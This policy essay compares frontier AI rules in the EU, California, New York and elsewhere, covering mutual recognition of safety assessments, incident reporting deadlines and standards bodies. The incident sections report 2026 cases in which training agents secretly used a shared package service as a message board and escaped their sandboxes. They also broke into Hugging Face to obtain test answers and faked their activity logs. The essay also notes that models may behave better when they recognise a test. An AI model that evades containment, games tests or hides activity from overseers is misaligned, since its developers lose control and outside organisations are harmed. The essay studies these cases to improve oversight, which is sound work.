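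Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78* reproduces a clause that lets the Commission exchange confidential information with foreign regulators where necessary, provided they have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Unlike the clause on assessment bodies, this one covers information about general-purpose models. It allows the EU to send files abroad but gives no legal weight to files it receives from foreign regulators.

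### What the American states allow

California has an equivalence clause, but it covers only the reporting of critical safety incidents and only federal rules. According to the text on the legal site Counsel Stack, the state's Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document whose reporting standards are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. If a company declares that it will follow the designated federal rule, California treats the company as compliant for as long as it follows that rule. A company that breaks the federal rule also violates California's law. The office must revoke the designation if the federal rule stops meeting the conditions for designation.

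Under California's equivalence clause, the federal rule need not require companies to report to the state, so California could stop hearing about incidents directly while remaining responsible for enforcing the law. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) copies the clause but requires a company that uses the federal route to send New York a copy of each report when it sends the original to Washington. This adds almost no work for the company. New York's version is the better model for any equivalence clause, because a regulator that never sees the reports cannot tell whether the other rule still works.

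Both clauses also accept a "guidance document", so a federal agency could supply the necessary text without waiting for Congress to pass a law.

Neither state could extend the idea to safety tests by changing a few words, because a regulator cannot accept a substitute for something it doesn't require, and Gluck points out that neither law explicitly requires any particular test. The audit that New York dropped from its original bill would have come closer. It would have been yearly, according to Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), and each large developer would have published a redacted report, giving other regulators at least one document per company to consider accepting.

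The states also differ in how widely they can share information. California's law lists the legislature, the governor, the federal government and appropriate state agencies as permitted recipients of its incident reports, but not foreign regulators. New York's office may send both incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks to "other governmental entities" at its discretion, which seems broad enough to include a regulator in Brussels or Seoul. The office can also consider new reporting requirements. It could arguably use that power to ask companies for a copy of the model report they already give the EU, so that New York would have the fuller file without having to ask the Commission.

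### Aircraft certification

Aviation is the best-known case of regulators relying on each other's technical judgement. An agreement between the United States and the EU took effect in 2011, after decades of narrower agreements with individual European countries. Under it, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) does the main certification work for an aircraft designed in America. The EU's agency, EASA, then validates that work before issuing its own certificate. EASA concentrates on places where the two sets of rules differ or the design is unusual, and it accepts the FAA's approval of many parts and minor changes without further review.

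EASA validated the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017. In October 2018 and March 2019 two of the aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after a flight-control function called MCAS responded to a faulty sensor by repeatedly pushing the nose down. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work on it independently. The FAA had also delegated much of the checking to Boeing's own employees. EASA was therefore relying on an agency that relied on Boeing, although outsiders saw approvals from two regulators.

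The agreement survived, but EASA used the powers it had kept. It grounded the aircraft a day before the FAA did. It then refused to rely on the FAA's assessment to lift the ban, reviewed flight controls well beyond MCAS, and flew its own tests. It cleared the aircraft in January 2021, ten weeks after the FAA, on slightly different terms. For example, pilots could disconnect a false stall warning, and airlines could not at first fly one kind of high-precision landing approach. EASA also announced that it would be more involved in later American projects. In the United States, a December 2020 law tightened the FAA's control over company staff who check aircraft on its behalf and required manufacturers to disclose more about safety-critical systems.

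The warning about delegation applies directly to AI because most evidence about frontier models comes from the companies that develop them. A government that accepts another government's assessment may therefore be relying on the company's own tests. In any file shared with another government, the assessor should identify which results it produced, which it checked, and which it took from the company.

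In other respects AI regulators are worse placed than aviation regulators. The FAA and EASA certify aircraft against long, detailed and similar requirements, while no AI regulator yet issues a certificate based on a common standard. An aircraft design stays largely the same for years, and the manufacturer needs approval to change it. By contrast, Anthropic went from version 5.1 of its Fable model to version 5.2 between September and November 2026. A model may also behave better when it recognises a test, which isn't a problem with aircraft. An aviation regulator that finds a mistake can ground every aircraft of a type, but nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded its weights.

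### Derivatives

Financial regulators faced a problem closer to that of AI law, since they had to decide whether foreign rules, rather than particular machines, were good enough. In 2009, after the financial crisis, the G20 governments agreed on common aims for derivatives, such as reporting trades and settling more of them through clearing houses, which stand between buyer and seller. But each country wrote its own rules, so a European bank that traded with Americans could owe similar duties to two regulators.

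The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) responded with "substituted compliance", in which a foreign firm follows its home country's rule instead of the American one. In December 2013 the CFTC issued findings on Australia, Canada, the EU, Hong Kong, Japan and Switzerland. It compared the rules one requirement at a time to see whether they achieved similar results, and accepted some but not others. It also kept the power to examine the firms, and could treat a breach of the home rule as a breach of its own. California's incident clause is designed in much the same way.

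The negotiations over clearing houses were slower. American and European officials announced a common approach to derivatives in July 2013, but the EU did not recognise the CFTC's rules for clearing houses until March 2016. One dispute was over whether the deposit held against losses on a trade should cover one day of price movements or two. The EU eventually accepted the American rules on condition that clearing houses used two days for certain trades. AI regulators could easily take as long to agree on how many tokens to allow in a cyber test.

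Equivalence can also be fragile. The European Commission's *What the EU is doing and why* explains that an EU equivalence finding in finance may be partial, conditional or limited in time. These features let the EU withdraw recognition when a foreign rule weakens, but they also give it leverage in unrelated quarrels. In 2019 it let its recognition of Swiss stock exchanges lapse during a wider dispute about Switzerland's relationship with the bloc. An AI company that built its testing around an equivalence finding could lose that recognition for reasons that had nothing to do with its models.

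The comparison with finance is weakest on the CFTC's main task, which was comparing rules. A rule on deposits specifies how much money a bank must hold. The EU Code and the state laws largely direct an AI company to set its own thresholds and follow them, so companies under identically worded laws could accept very different levels of danger. Before finding two sets of AI rules equivalent, regulators would have to examine the thresholds and safeguards that companies actually use, or wait until regulators had set a common minimum. Finance also differs because regulators can watch trades and deposits daily, and a firm can usually repay a loss.

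### Forty-five agreements or one

If ten jurisdictions each sign a separate agreement with every other, they need 45 agreements (10 × 9 ÷ 2), and an eleventh member would add ten more. Under a single joint agreement, the eleventh member would only have to sign the existing text.

NAAIMES has ten members, but France should be counted with the EU, whose AI Office supervises general-purpose models for the whole bloc. That leaves nine jurisdictions, which would need 36 mutual agreements to cover every pair. They would need 72 one-way equivalence findings, because a finding by Japan about Canada would not oblige Canada to reciprocate.

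These figures overstate the advantage of a joint agreement, because ten governments may take far longer to agree than two, and the least willing can delay or weaken the text. Bilateral agreements can start with pairs of governments that have capable laboratories and trust each other. A sensible compromise is for two or three governments to write a single agreement that others can join on the same terms.

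### How much safety a second assessment adds

Mutual acceptance saves work by removing repeated assessments, but some of those assessments would have caught mistakes. Suppose each of three assessors misses a real danger one time in five. If they work independently, all three miss it in 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.8% of cases. If one assessor does the work and the other two accept its result, the danger goes undetected in 20% of cases, 25 times as often.

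For real assessors, the rate falls between these figures because they tend to make the same mistakes. They may use the same benchmarks, buy tests from the same supplier, receive the same altered version of a model from its developer, or face a model that hides the same ability from all of them. Suppose each assessor misses 20% of dangers, and half of those misses have a shared cause. Then all three miss the same 10% of dangers, and each independently misses one in nine of the rest. All three therefore miss 10% + 90% × (1/9)³, or about 10.1% of dangers.

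Spot checks restore part of the protection. In the table, a spot check means each of the two relying regulators picks one model in four at random and repeats the whole assessment.

| Arrangement | Average number of full assessments | Missed by all, if mistakes are independent | Missed by all, if half have a shared cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| One assesses, two accept | 1 | 20% | 20% |
| One assesses, two make spot checks | 1.5 | 12.8% | 16.0% |
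| Two assess, one accepts | 2 | 4% | 11.1% |
| All three assess | 3 | 0.8% | 10.1% |

When assessors share mistakes, the second full assessment lowers the risk by almost nine percentage points and the third by only one. Adding more assessors who use the same methods could never lower it below 10%. Governments that can afford two assessments should therefore make them as different as possible, with separate staff, tests and suppliers.

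Random checks also help regulators learn whether they can trust an assessor. In the independent version of the example, repeating an assessment of a dangerous model exposes a mistake 16% of the time, so ten such repeats have an 83% chance of exposing at least one. But companies release few frontier models a year, and many will not be near any threshold, so ten repeats could take years. Regulators would learn faster by planting known dangers in test models and seeing whether the assessor finds them.

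More assessors also produce more false alarms. If three independent assessors each wrongly flag 5% of harmless models, and any one of them can delay a release, together they will delay about 14% of harmless models. Companies can fairly object to this. Regulators could address the objection by agreeing to repeat the test quickly, instead of automatically delaying the release, when only one assessor flags a model.

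The calculation leaves out Christoph's objection that countries hoping to build their own AI industry may prefer domestic assessments, even at a higher cost, because they want the expertise. This preference is also reasonable on safety grounds, because a regulator that always accepts others' work will soon have nobody who can tell when that work is poor.

### One cyber assessment, two regulators

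Suppose the EU's AI Office has assessed a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks, and a South Korean regulator wants to use the result. In this invented case, both regulators require 30 runs of The Last Ones, UK AISI's simulated attack on a company network. The EU demands extra safeguards when the lower confidence bound on the success rate exceeds 5%. South Korea is stricter and demands them after a single success.

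The AI Office could send the file under the confidentiality clause once South Korea had signed the necessary arrangement. The company could hand over its own copy more quickly, but it might not have the full record of the test if the Commission had made it switch off logging.

| Part of the file | What it contains here | What South Korea does with it |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | The exact model version, a digital fingerprint of its weights, and its host | Confirms that the company offers the same version to Koreans |
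| Assessor | Who ran the test, who paid, and recent contracts with AI companies | Decides whether the assessor was independent enough |
| Origin of evidence | Which results the AI Office produced, checked or took from the company | Discounts or repeats the company's own results |
| Test conditions | The completed test protocol, including a limit of 100 million tokens and safeguards switched off | Checks that they match its own |
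| Results | 3 complete attacks in 30 runs, the cost of each run and the cause of each failure | Applies its own threshold |
| Safeguards | How often customer checks, refusals and monitoring failed, for each release condition | Repeats tests that depend on Korean language or identity papers |
| Limitations | No human defenders, and no test of attacks on power or water systems | Decides whether to order further tests |
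| Expiry | Changes to the model, its tools or its safeguards that require a new test | Asks the company to report any such change |

Three successes in 30 runs give a lower bound of 2.1% on the success rate. The model is below the EU's threshold but above South Korea's. Both regulators have accepted the same measurement and correctly reached different decisions.

The South Korean regulator then does 30 more runs as a spot check and gets five successes. Chance easily explains the difference from the EU's three, so the check supports the EU's work. Fifteen successes would have suggested that something was wrong with one of the tests. The combined result is eight successes in 60 runs, with a lower bound of 5.9%. This is above the EU's 5% limit, so the AI Office should require safeguards too.

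Each regulator should therefore share its file with the other, and they should agree in advance to combine their runs. Otherwise either could ignore the other's runs when the results were inconvenient.

Each government still decides how much danger to accept, whether the model may go to the public, to vetted customers or to nobody, how long a company has to repair a failed safeguard, and what penalty to impose. A government whose hospitals are slow to install security updates may reasonably be stricter than its neighbour about the same model. Each government also keeps its emergency powers. The Commission can keep a model off the market before it formally opens a case, even if South Korea has approved it, when there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the company appears to have broken the Act.

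A cyber test is cheap to repeat, so relying on another regulator's result saves fairly little money. The savings would be larger for biological misuse, where a laboratory trial can involve more than a hundred people and take months. A regulator can also least afford to repeat these trials to check their results, so it would have to put more effort into examining a trial's design before the trial began, ideally by helping to write it.

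### Microsoft's proposal

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can't Wait* (December 2026) proposes a similar system. Governments would require testing before release for the most advanced models, with more outside scrutiny as risk rises. To avoid repeating one another's work, they would agree on compatible test specifications, standards of evidence and qualifications for evaluators, and run joint exercises. They could then recognise one another's assessments "where requirements and methods are equivalent". Each government would keep authority over requirements, oversight and the most consequential decisions.

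Microsoft has an obvious interest in fewer assessments. It signed a testing agreement with the US centre on May 5, 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing*) and has a separate agreement with UK AISI (Microsoft, *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation*). But it is also asking for compulsory tests that it could have opposed, which makes its proposal harder to dismiss as an attempt to avoid scrutiny. Smaller companies may benefit more from fewer assessments, since they have fewer staff to deal with several regulators. *A five step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, on the OECD's AI policy site, argues that standardised evaluations could help new firms enter the market.

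The condition for recognition is stricter than it needs to be for measurements. Two governments need equivalent methods to trust each other's measurements, but they don't need equivalent requirements, as the case of the EU and South Korea shows. If recognition required both to have the same threshold, a stricter government could never use a more lenient one's test results. Regulators could drop the need for equivalent requirements for measurements and keep it for approvals, where one government accepts another's decision that a model is safe enough to release.

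In another respect, the condition is too weak. Two assessors who use equivalent methods can still miss the same risk, and requiring the same qualifications in every country could make this more likely by making evaluators more alike. Microsoft's plan would be safer if the receiving government chose and ran some of the tests in each assessment itself.

Microsoft could help test this before any government changes its law. It could let the American and British centres exchange complete files on its next model, and each centre could repeat a randomly chosen part of the other's work. The two governments would learn how often their assessors disagree, which nobody can yet estimate for a leading model.

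## Sharing incidents and revising the standards

Regulators can learn from incidents about dangers that all their assessments have missed. In July 2026, for example, the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, used a kind of teamwork that OpenAI had not set out to test.

### What the Hugging Face break-in revealed

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in back to May. OpenAI was training agents on isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, and many of the agents were supposed to work alone and without internet access. On May 12 one agent left a note for the others in a shared service that supplied software packages. Agents went on to use the service as a message board, where they shared a way to make it fetch pages from the internet. By July 4 they had overloaded it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, which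 wiped the board, but the agents soon had a new one. On July 10 an agent found working Hugging Face credentials on the public internet. The next day agents used two previously unknown flaws to run their own code on Hugging Face's servers, to get the answers to ExploitGym, a hacking test that OpenAI had set them.

About 1,200 agents found the message board and 700 joined the attack, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Testing agents one at a time would not have revealed this behaviour. ExploitGym's 898 tasks also included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. A standard for cyber tests could address this weakness by giving agents an acceptable way to give up.

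Some of the failures were human. An OpenAI team noticed message-board activity and forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know how much those signs mattered. KQED reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI connected the attack to its tests. Regulators can't learn from a capability score whether warnings inside a company reach someone who will act on them.

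### The September pause and other incidents

A smaller incident on September 20 tested the repairs. An agent in a training sandbox reached a public chatbot through a gap in the filtering of DNS, the system that turns web names into addresses. OpenAI's monitor raised an alert within 15 minutes and people stepped in three minutes later, but the run ended only after two and a half hours, according to *接连发生失控事件 OpenAI再次暂停其最先进模型训练*, a report for the Chinese broadcaster CCTV (吴, 2026). *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (Forkast, 2026) reports that the automatic shutdown had failed. The agent did little harm, but regulators now have a figure for how long a leading company took to stop a model after detecting a problem.

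OpenAI then paused training of its latest models for the second time in three months. Kahn (2026) reports in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the security upgrades the company had made since July had proved insufficient. OpenAI promised to resume only once it was confident that it had additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again.

The announcement came hours after OpenAI disclosed that agents had misbehaved on US government websites during the summer. *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) describes two of the cases, which appear in the table with the year's other main incidents.

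| Incident | What the agents did | Who found out, and how |
|---|---|---|
| German website, May | Took over a wiki forum and used it as a message board | The public, weeks later, after a Reuters investigation |
| Hugging Face, July | Broke into its servers and copied some private data | Hugging Face detected it. OpenAI notified the company and disclosed its own role on July 21 |
| US Securities and Exchange Commission, summer | Posted freely available information elsewhere on the internet without instructions to do so | OpenAI warned the agency, which found no access to nonpublic information |
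| US Department of Education, summer | Found developer keys and used them to collect data that proved to be public | OpenAI warned the department, which found no effect on its website or databases |
| OpenAI sandbox, September 20 | Reached a public chatbot | OpenAI published a technical report on September 25 |
| Anthropic and Meta | Gained unauthorised access to other organisations' working systems | The companies disclosed it |

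The evaluator Transluce gave a more serious account of the Education Department case. It reported that agents that appeared to be OpenAI's tried and failed to hack the site. OpenAI has not confirmed this.

No regulator first learned of any of these incidents through a published report under a frontier AI law. California's attorney general opened an investigation in September and served OpenAI with a subpoena about ten weeks after the company's first disclosure (Duball, *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*). He sued the company in November, blaming the Hugging Face hack on a lack of safeguards (CalMatters, *California is suing OpenAI over its ‘rogue’ AI agent hack*, 2026). A lawsuit can compel more detail than an incident form, but it is a slow way to warn other companies about a flaw in their sandboxes.

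### What companies must report

Reporting deadlines are the easiest part of the three regimes to compare. The EU's come from the safety chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (drafted by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025). The EU AI Act itself requires reports on frontier models "without undue delay". California's deadlines are in the statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025). Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* sets out New York's, which apply from January 2027.

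| | EU Code | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the report? | The AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services |
| When does the clock start? | When the company learns that its model was involved | When it discovers the incident | When it reasonably believes an incident occurred |
| What is the normal deadline? | 2 days for serious, irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cyber breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | 15 days | 72 hours |
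| What if lives are at immediate risk? | No separate deadline | 24 hours, to the police or another suitable authority | 24 hours |
| Are harmless near misses reportable? | No | No | No |

The definitions of an incident matter more than the reporting deadlines. California and New York share a list of four "critical safety incidents". Three require actual harm: theft of or tampering with a model's weights that injures or kills someone, loss of control of a model that injures or kills someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to evade controls or monitoring. It counts only if it happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

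The 24-hour rule has the same limitation because it applies only to a "critical safety incident" that poses an imminent risk to life. Unless the model has deceived its developer, the company normally has to give an urgent warning only after somebody has been hurt.

A California official told legislators on August 10 that the Hugging Face hack "did not meet the threshold". Arnold and Llerena (2026) had reached a similar but less firm view in July, in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. They thought the deception clause might apply but could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they did. METR's investigation, published later in August, found that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs. This strengthens the case that the agents were deceptive, but a prosecutor would still have to show a materially greater risk of catastrophe. A company may need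 to investigate for weeks before it can decide whether it must report an incident, even though the report is meant to start the investigation.

The EU Code fits the case better because it lists serious cyber breaches and doesn't require an injury. But the AI Act governs models placed on the market, and the main cause was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. A company could argue that the Act doesn't cover an incident caused only by such a model. EU law also imposes no general duty to report less serious events. Draft guidance from the European Commission (2025), written for high-risk systems, notes that the Act defines a "serious incident" but not an "incident".

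### One break-in, hour by hour

Suppose an agent leaves its sandbox during a test and breaks into the computer systems of a company that stores patient records for a hospital. Eight hours later, the developer's staff confirm that their agent did it and shut it down. Twenty hours after the break-in, they learn that a patient has been injured because doctors could not see her records, and that other patients are still in danger. The New York law is in force, and the agent did not try to deceive its developer.

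| Hour | What happens or falls due |
|---|---|
| 0 | The agent breaks in |
| 8 | Staff confirm the cause. The EU clock for a cyber breach starts, but neither state's does |
| 20 | Staff learn of the injury. Both state clocks start, if the break-in counts as loss of control |
| 44 | California and New York: emergency warning |
| 68 | EU: report due if the records are lost for good |
| 92 | New York: ordinary report |
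| 128 | EU: report on the cyber breach |
| 380 | California: ordinary report |

The deadline at hour 68 depends on whether the disruption is irreversible. According to the law firm Freshfields, the loss of patient data is an example of irreversible disruption under the draft EU guidance, and companies that are still unsure should send a first report within two days. The company might therefore have to contact European officials before its engineers know whether the backups work.

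If nobody had been hurt, the company would have had to report the incident to the EU by hour 128 but not to either of the two states, even though the agent would have behaved the same way. Regulators who counted reports would conclude that a dangerous incident had happened in Europe but not in America.

### A single form and severity scale

A common scale could classify an incident by how far the agent got and whether it hurt anyone. The levels and deadlines below are one possible version.

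| Level | Definition | First report to every regulator |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Near miss | A model gets past a barrier meant to contain it, but affects nothing outside the company | 15 days |
| 2. Outside breach | A model enters or alters somebody else's system without permission | 72 hours |
| 3. Injury or danger | Somebody is hurt, or people or essential services are in immediate danger | 24 hours |
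| 4. Catastrophe | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage | At once |

The hospital case would start at level 2, with a report due at hour 80. The injury would raise it to level 3 and bring the deadline forward to hour 44. All the regulators would receive the same form at the same time, and California would not have to wait up to two more weeks for an ordinary report. If nobody were hurt, they would still receive the form by hour 80.

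Level 1 could have made the most difference in 2026. If OpenAI's staff had reported the forbidden internet access they saw in late May, regulators would have known by mid-June, about four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. A warning might also have led other companies to check their own package services. But the definition has to be narrow, because regulators would learn very little if companies reported every conversation their monitors flagged.

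California's form requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short description and whether it involved internal use. Arnold and Llerena list other details investigators would want, such as how strong the sandbox was, what instructions the agents had, which safeguards were off, who detected the problem and how long it took to stop. The company could send the basic facts first and the rest after containing the incident. Arnold and Llerena suggest longer deadlines for many events, including ones like the Hugging Face breach, so that staff can concentrate on repairs. A short first notice within 72 hours would mostly address that concern.

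Other industries already use such scales. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, points to the standard classes for nuclear accidents, which let officials in different countries interpret an event without first arguing over terms. He also warns that AI incidents have less distinct boundaries. The Education Department case, for example, could be level 1 or 2, depending on whether using somebody's exposed keys to fetch public data counts as entering their system. First ratings can also be badly wrong. Japan provisionally rated the Fukushima accident at level 4 in March 2011 and raised it to the maximum of 7 a month later. A company should therefore have to choose the higher level when in doubt, and regulators should be able to change the rating.

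The Geneva Centre for Security Policy's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) proposes a common definition of an incident and a reporting deadline of about 72 hours. The definition would include theft of model weights, autonomous cyber attacks that cause harm, failed biological safeguards, deception that bypasses safety measures, significant loss of control and "behaviors outside intended limits". The last item is too broad for a 72-hour deadline, because agents often exceed their instructions in small ways. But the list would cover a break-in with no injuries, which the state laws arguably miss.

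According to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2025), the EU wants its reporting to match the work of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies that runs an AI Incidents Monitor. The monitor draws on news reports, so it is useful for counting public events but misses the near misses that companies keep private. OpenAI is drafting its own framework for disclosing misalignment incidents (TechRadar's *OpenAI hid AI agent hijacking of German wiki forum for weeks*). Writing that framework around a common scale now would be better than reconciling several companies' versions later.

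### The channel between Washington and Beijing

China is outside all three reporting regimes, but the White House announced a direct channel with Beijing on September 25, 2026. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments. They agreed to "establish a bilateral communication channel" for incidents and to hold a regular dialogue on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November (Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The American text refers to "SI incidents", from President Trump's preferred term, super intelligence, while the Chinese text refers to "AI incidents".

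Neither sentence defines an incident or sets a deadline. A sensible first use of incident sharing would be for an attack that one country traces to the other, when officials need to know quickly whether a government ordered it or a company lost control of an agent. Hugging Face took days to learn who had attacked it, even though both companies involved were American. If the agents had belonged to a Chinese developer and the servers to a US agency, five days of uncertainty could have been dangerous.

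A phone line between governments helps only if both sides answer it. After the United States shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) argues that the two governments should get used to talking before a crisis. They could exchange a routine message every week and practise with invented incidents. Using the severity scale would also help, because a message such as "level 2, our company, agent stopped" reveals no trade secrets and is hard to mistranslate.

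### From reports to revised standards

Starting on January 1, 2027, California's Office of Emergency Services must publish an annual, anonymised summary of the incidents it has reviewed. If the state's reading of the law is right, the first summary will omit the Hugging Face hack. The Carnegie report by Singer, Ziosi and colleagues presents SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policy, but the law can't do this well if it excludes the year's most informative event.

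Pooling reports would help because serious incidents are rare at any one company. If each of six companies has a serious escape once every two years on average, a regulator who hears from only one company has about a 39% chance of learning of at least one escape in a year. With reports from all six, the chance is 95%.

California may be unable to share its incident reports with regulators abroad, so the simplest way to pool reports is for each company to send the same form to every regulator. Each incident would need a single reference number so that analysts don't count one break-in three times. The company would also need to report how many actions its agents took, so that analysts can compare rates. A company with 4 near misses in 50 million agent actions has four times the rate of one with 12 in 600 million.

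Companies won't report near misses candidly if each one brings a lawsuit. American aviation deals with this by having pilots report to NASA, which removes their names, rather than to the regulator that could punish them. AI regulators could similarly promise not to fine a company for a level 1 incident that it reported on time. The promise shouldn't cover concealment or injuries.

The data could then correct assumptions in the standards. Suppose a company's monitors catch all 300 of an auditor's imitation escapes, which suggests a miss rate below 1%. Over the next year the company has 20 real near misses. Its monitors catch 14, and staff or outsiders find the other 6. The measured miss rate is 30%, with a 95% interval from 12% to 54%. The imitations were evidently too easy, so regulators should make them harder and stop accepting the 1% figure. The true rate may be even higher, because the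 20 cases exclude any escapes that went undetected.

Regulators could jointly investigate incidents at level 2 and above. METR and Redwood Research examined the Hugging Face incident with OpenAI's permission, but their agreement limited them to 18 days of activity, from June 26 to July 13, and excluded how well the company's safeguards and response had worked. A joint team would also need the power to examine the months before the incident, including who saw the warnings in May. It should finish by identifying which test, threshold or safeguard would have caught the incident and what should change.

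A rule written in response to an incident shouldn't be too specific. The agents escaped through a package service in July and through DNS in September, so a rule about package services would not have prevented the second escape. A better rule would require a sandbox to withstand a long attack by the strongest model the company plans to run in it, and require staff to practise the emergency shutdown.

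Each change to a standard should get a new version number. If regulators add a shutdown drill to version 1.0 of a cyber standard and call the result 1.1, anyone reading an old assessment knows that only the drill is missing. Version 2.0 would mean that regulators had changed the test or the threshold, so they could not compare old and new scores directly.

Standards also need an expiry date, perhaps 12 months after publication, or sooner if the leading models begin to pass a test every time, as two have on AISI's Zero Energy. If governments haven't agreed on a replacement by then, the expired standard could remain as a minimum to avoid having none at all, but companies would have to offer further evidence that they were safe.

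### Rules as experiments

The best argument against early harmonisation is that nobody yet knows which rules work. If New York requires reports within 72 hours and California within 15 days, officials can see whether faster reports are more useful or just contain less information. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues make a similar case, describing California's law as an experiment that could inform federal policy and warning that acting too soon risks entrenching ineffective rules. A common standard adopted in 2025 would probably have copied California's definition of a critical safety incident, and every government would now be missing the events that definition leaves out.

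These state experiments lack a control group. OpenAI does not train separate models for New York and California, so a strict rule in New York can change what the company does everywhere. By comparing states, officials can learn about reports, fines and paperwork, but much less about whether a rule makes models safer. A lax rule in one state can also endanger the others, because an AI agent that escapes there can break into a server anywhere in the country. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis, who made the classic case for states as laboratories in 1932, assumed that a state could experiment "without risk to the rest of the country".

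Regulators need common measurements even to compare deadlines. If the EU received twelve reports in a year and California none, the difference might come from the definitions, the deadlines or companies' willingness to comply. With the same form, analysts could apply California's definition to the EU's twelve incidents and count how many fall outside it. Regulators can share the form and the severity scale while keeping different deadlines, fines and thresholds for action, and they would learn more from those differences than they do now.

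A common form would still limit what people look for. Few officials designing one in 2025 would have included a box for agents that leave each other messages in a software service. Each regulator should be free to add its own questions, and the annual revision could adopt those that proved useful. New York's new office could use its rule-making power to try this first.

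## Who would keep the standards, and what to do about those outside them

A standard that expires after 12 months needs an organisation to revise it on time, and no organisation has that job yet. It could go to the existing network of government institutes, a formal standards body such as ISO, a body run by the AI companies, or a new international organisation. But governments disagree about whether international oversight of AI should exist.

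### The candidates

| Candidate | Speed | Expertise | Legitimacy | Power to enforce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network of government institutes (NAAIMES) | Months for a guidance document | High, since members test leading models themselves | Ten members, without China | None of its own |
| Formal standards bodies (ISO) | Years | Strong on managing risk, weak on testing frontier models | Broad, with China and the United States both voting | None, unless a law refers to the standard |
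| Industry body (planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI) | Probably fast once it exists | Highest, with direct access to the models | Weak, since its founders would be judging themselves | Not yet announced |
| New international organisation | Slow to create | It would have to hire experts | Potentially the broadest | Could be strong if members tie it to trade |

NAAIMES could start soonest. In 2026 it went from a list of shared principles to its first guidance document in about five months. Özcan and colleagues would ideally leave such standards to global bodies like ISO, but they consider those bodies too slow for AI. They think government institutes are especially well placed to develop thresholds and test methods.

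The network's main weakness is its narrow membership. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (Guey, Bougault and colleagues, 2026) rates the openness of 15 international AI agreements and institutions from 0, for a closed club, to 1, for a body that any state can join. The network got 0.25, the lowest score. The network also can't enforce anything. UK AISI and its American counterpart are not regulators, so they can agree on how to measure a model's success at a cyber attack but can't make a company respond to the result.

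National standards bodies from the United States, China and Europe already vote in ISO, and the EU can adopt ISO standards and give them legal weight. But ISO reviews its standards only every five years, and a token limit for a cyber test could be out of date within a year. ISO would be better suited to the parts that change slowly, such as vocabulary, the format of evaluation reports and the qualifications of auditors.

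Google, OpenAI and Anthropic hope to launch their own body, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying outside auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The idea came from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who wanted the industry to provide most of its funding so the body could attract top technical staff and afford large-scale testing (The Straits Times, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body*).

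The companies' model is FINRA, which regulates brokerage firms in the United States. But FINRA's power comes from the law. Brokers who deal with the public generally have to join, FINRA can fine or expel them, and a government agency approves its rules. The government would not oversee the AI body, and its founders have not announced what it could do to a member that broke the rules. Stan adds that the companies first wanted federal oversight, but a draft executive order failed to win enough support within the Trump administration.

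Smaller companies also object. The head of the Canadian AI company Cohere accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety, and asked who would write the rules and whose interests they would protect. The question is reasonable, because if the founders required $20 million of testing for every model, they could easily absorb the cost, but it could keep a small rival out of the market.

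No candidate is good at everything, so governments could divide the work. NAAIMES could maintain the tests and reference models, and ISO could maintain the formats and definitions. The industry body could supply money, data and technical staff, with governments approving its rules as the US government approves FINRA's. Each government would still set its own thresholds above the common floor. No existing organisation checks whether each state enforces that floor, so that job would remain unfilled.

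### Certifying states instead of companies

Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023), in *International Governance of Civilian AI*, designed an organisation for that job. Their International AI Organization would certify states, and each state would supervise its own companies. It would work as follows:

1. A founding group of states agrees on minimum standards for AI companies, large data centres and national regulators.
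2. Each member writes the standards into its own law.
3. The organisation examines the member's laws and its ability to enforce them, and certifies the member if both are good enough.
4. Members ban imports of products that rely on AI from uncertified states. They can also refuse to export advanced chips to those states.
5. Under a stricter version, a member that doesn't impose these bans loses its own certificate.

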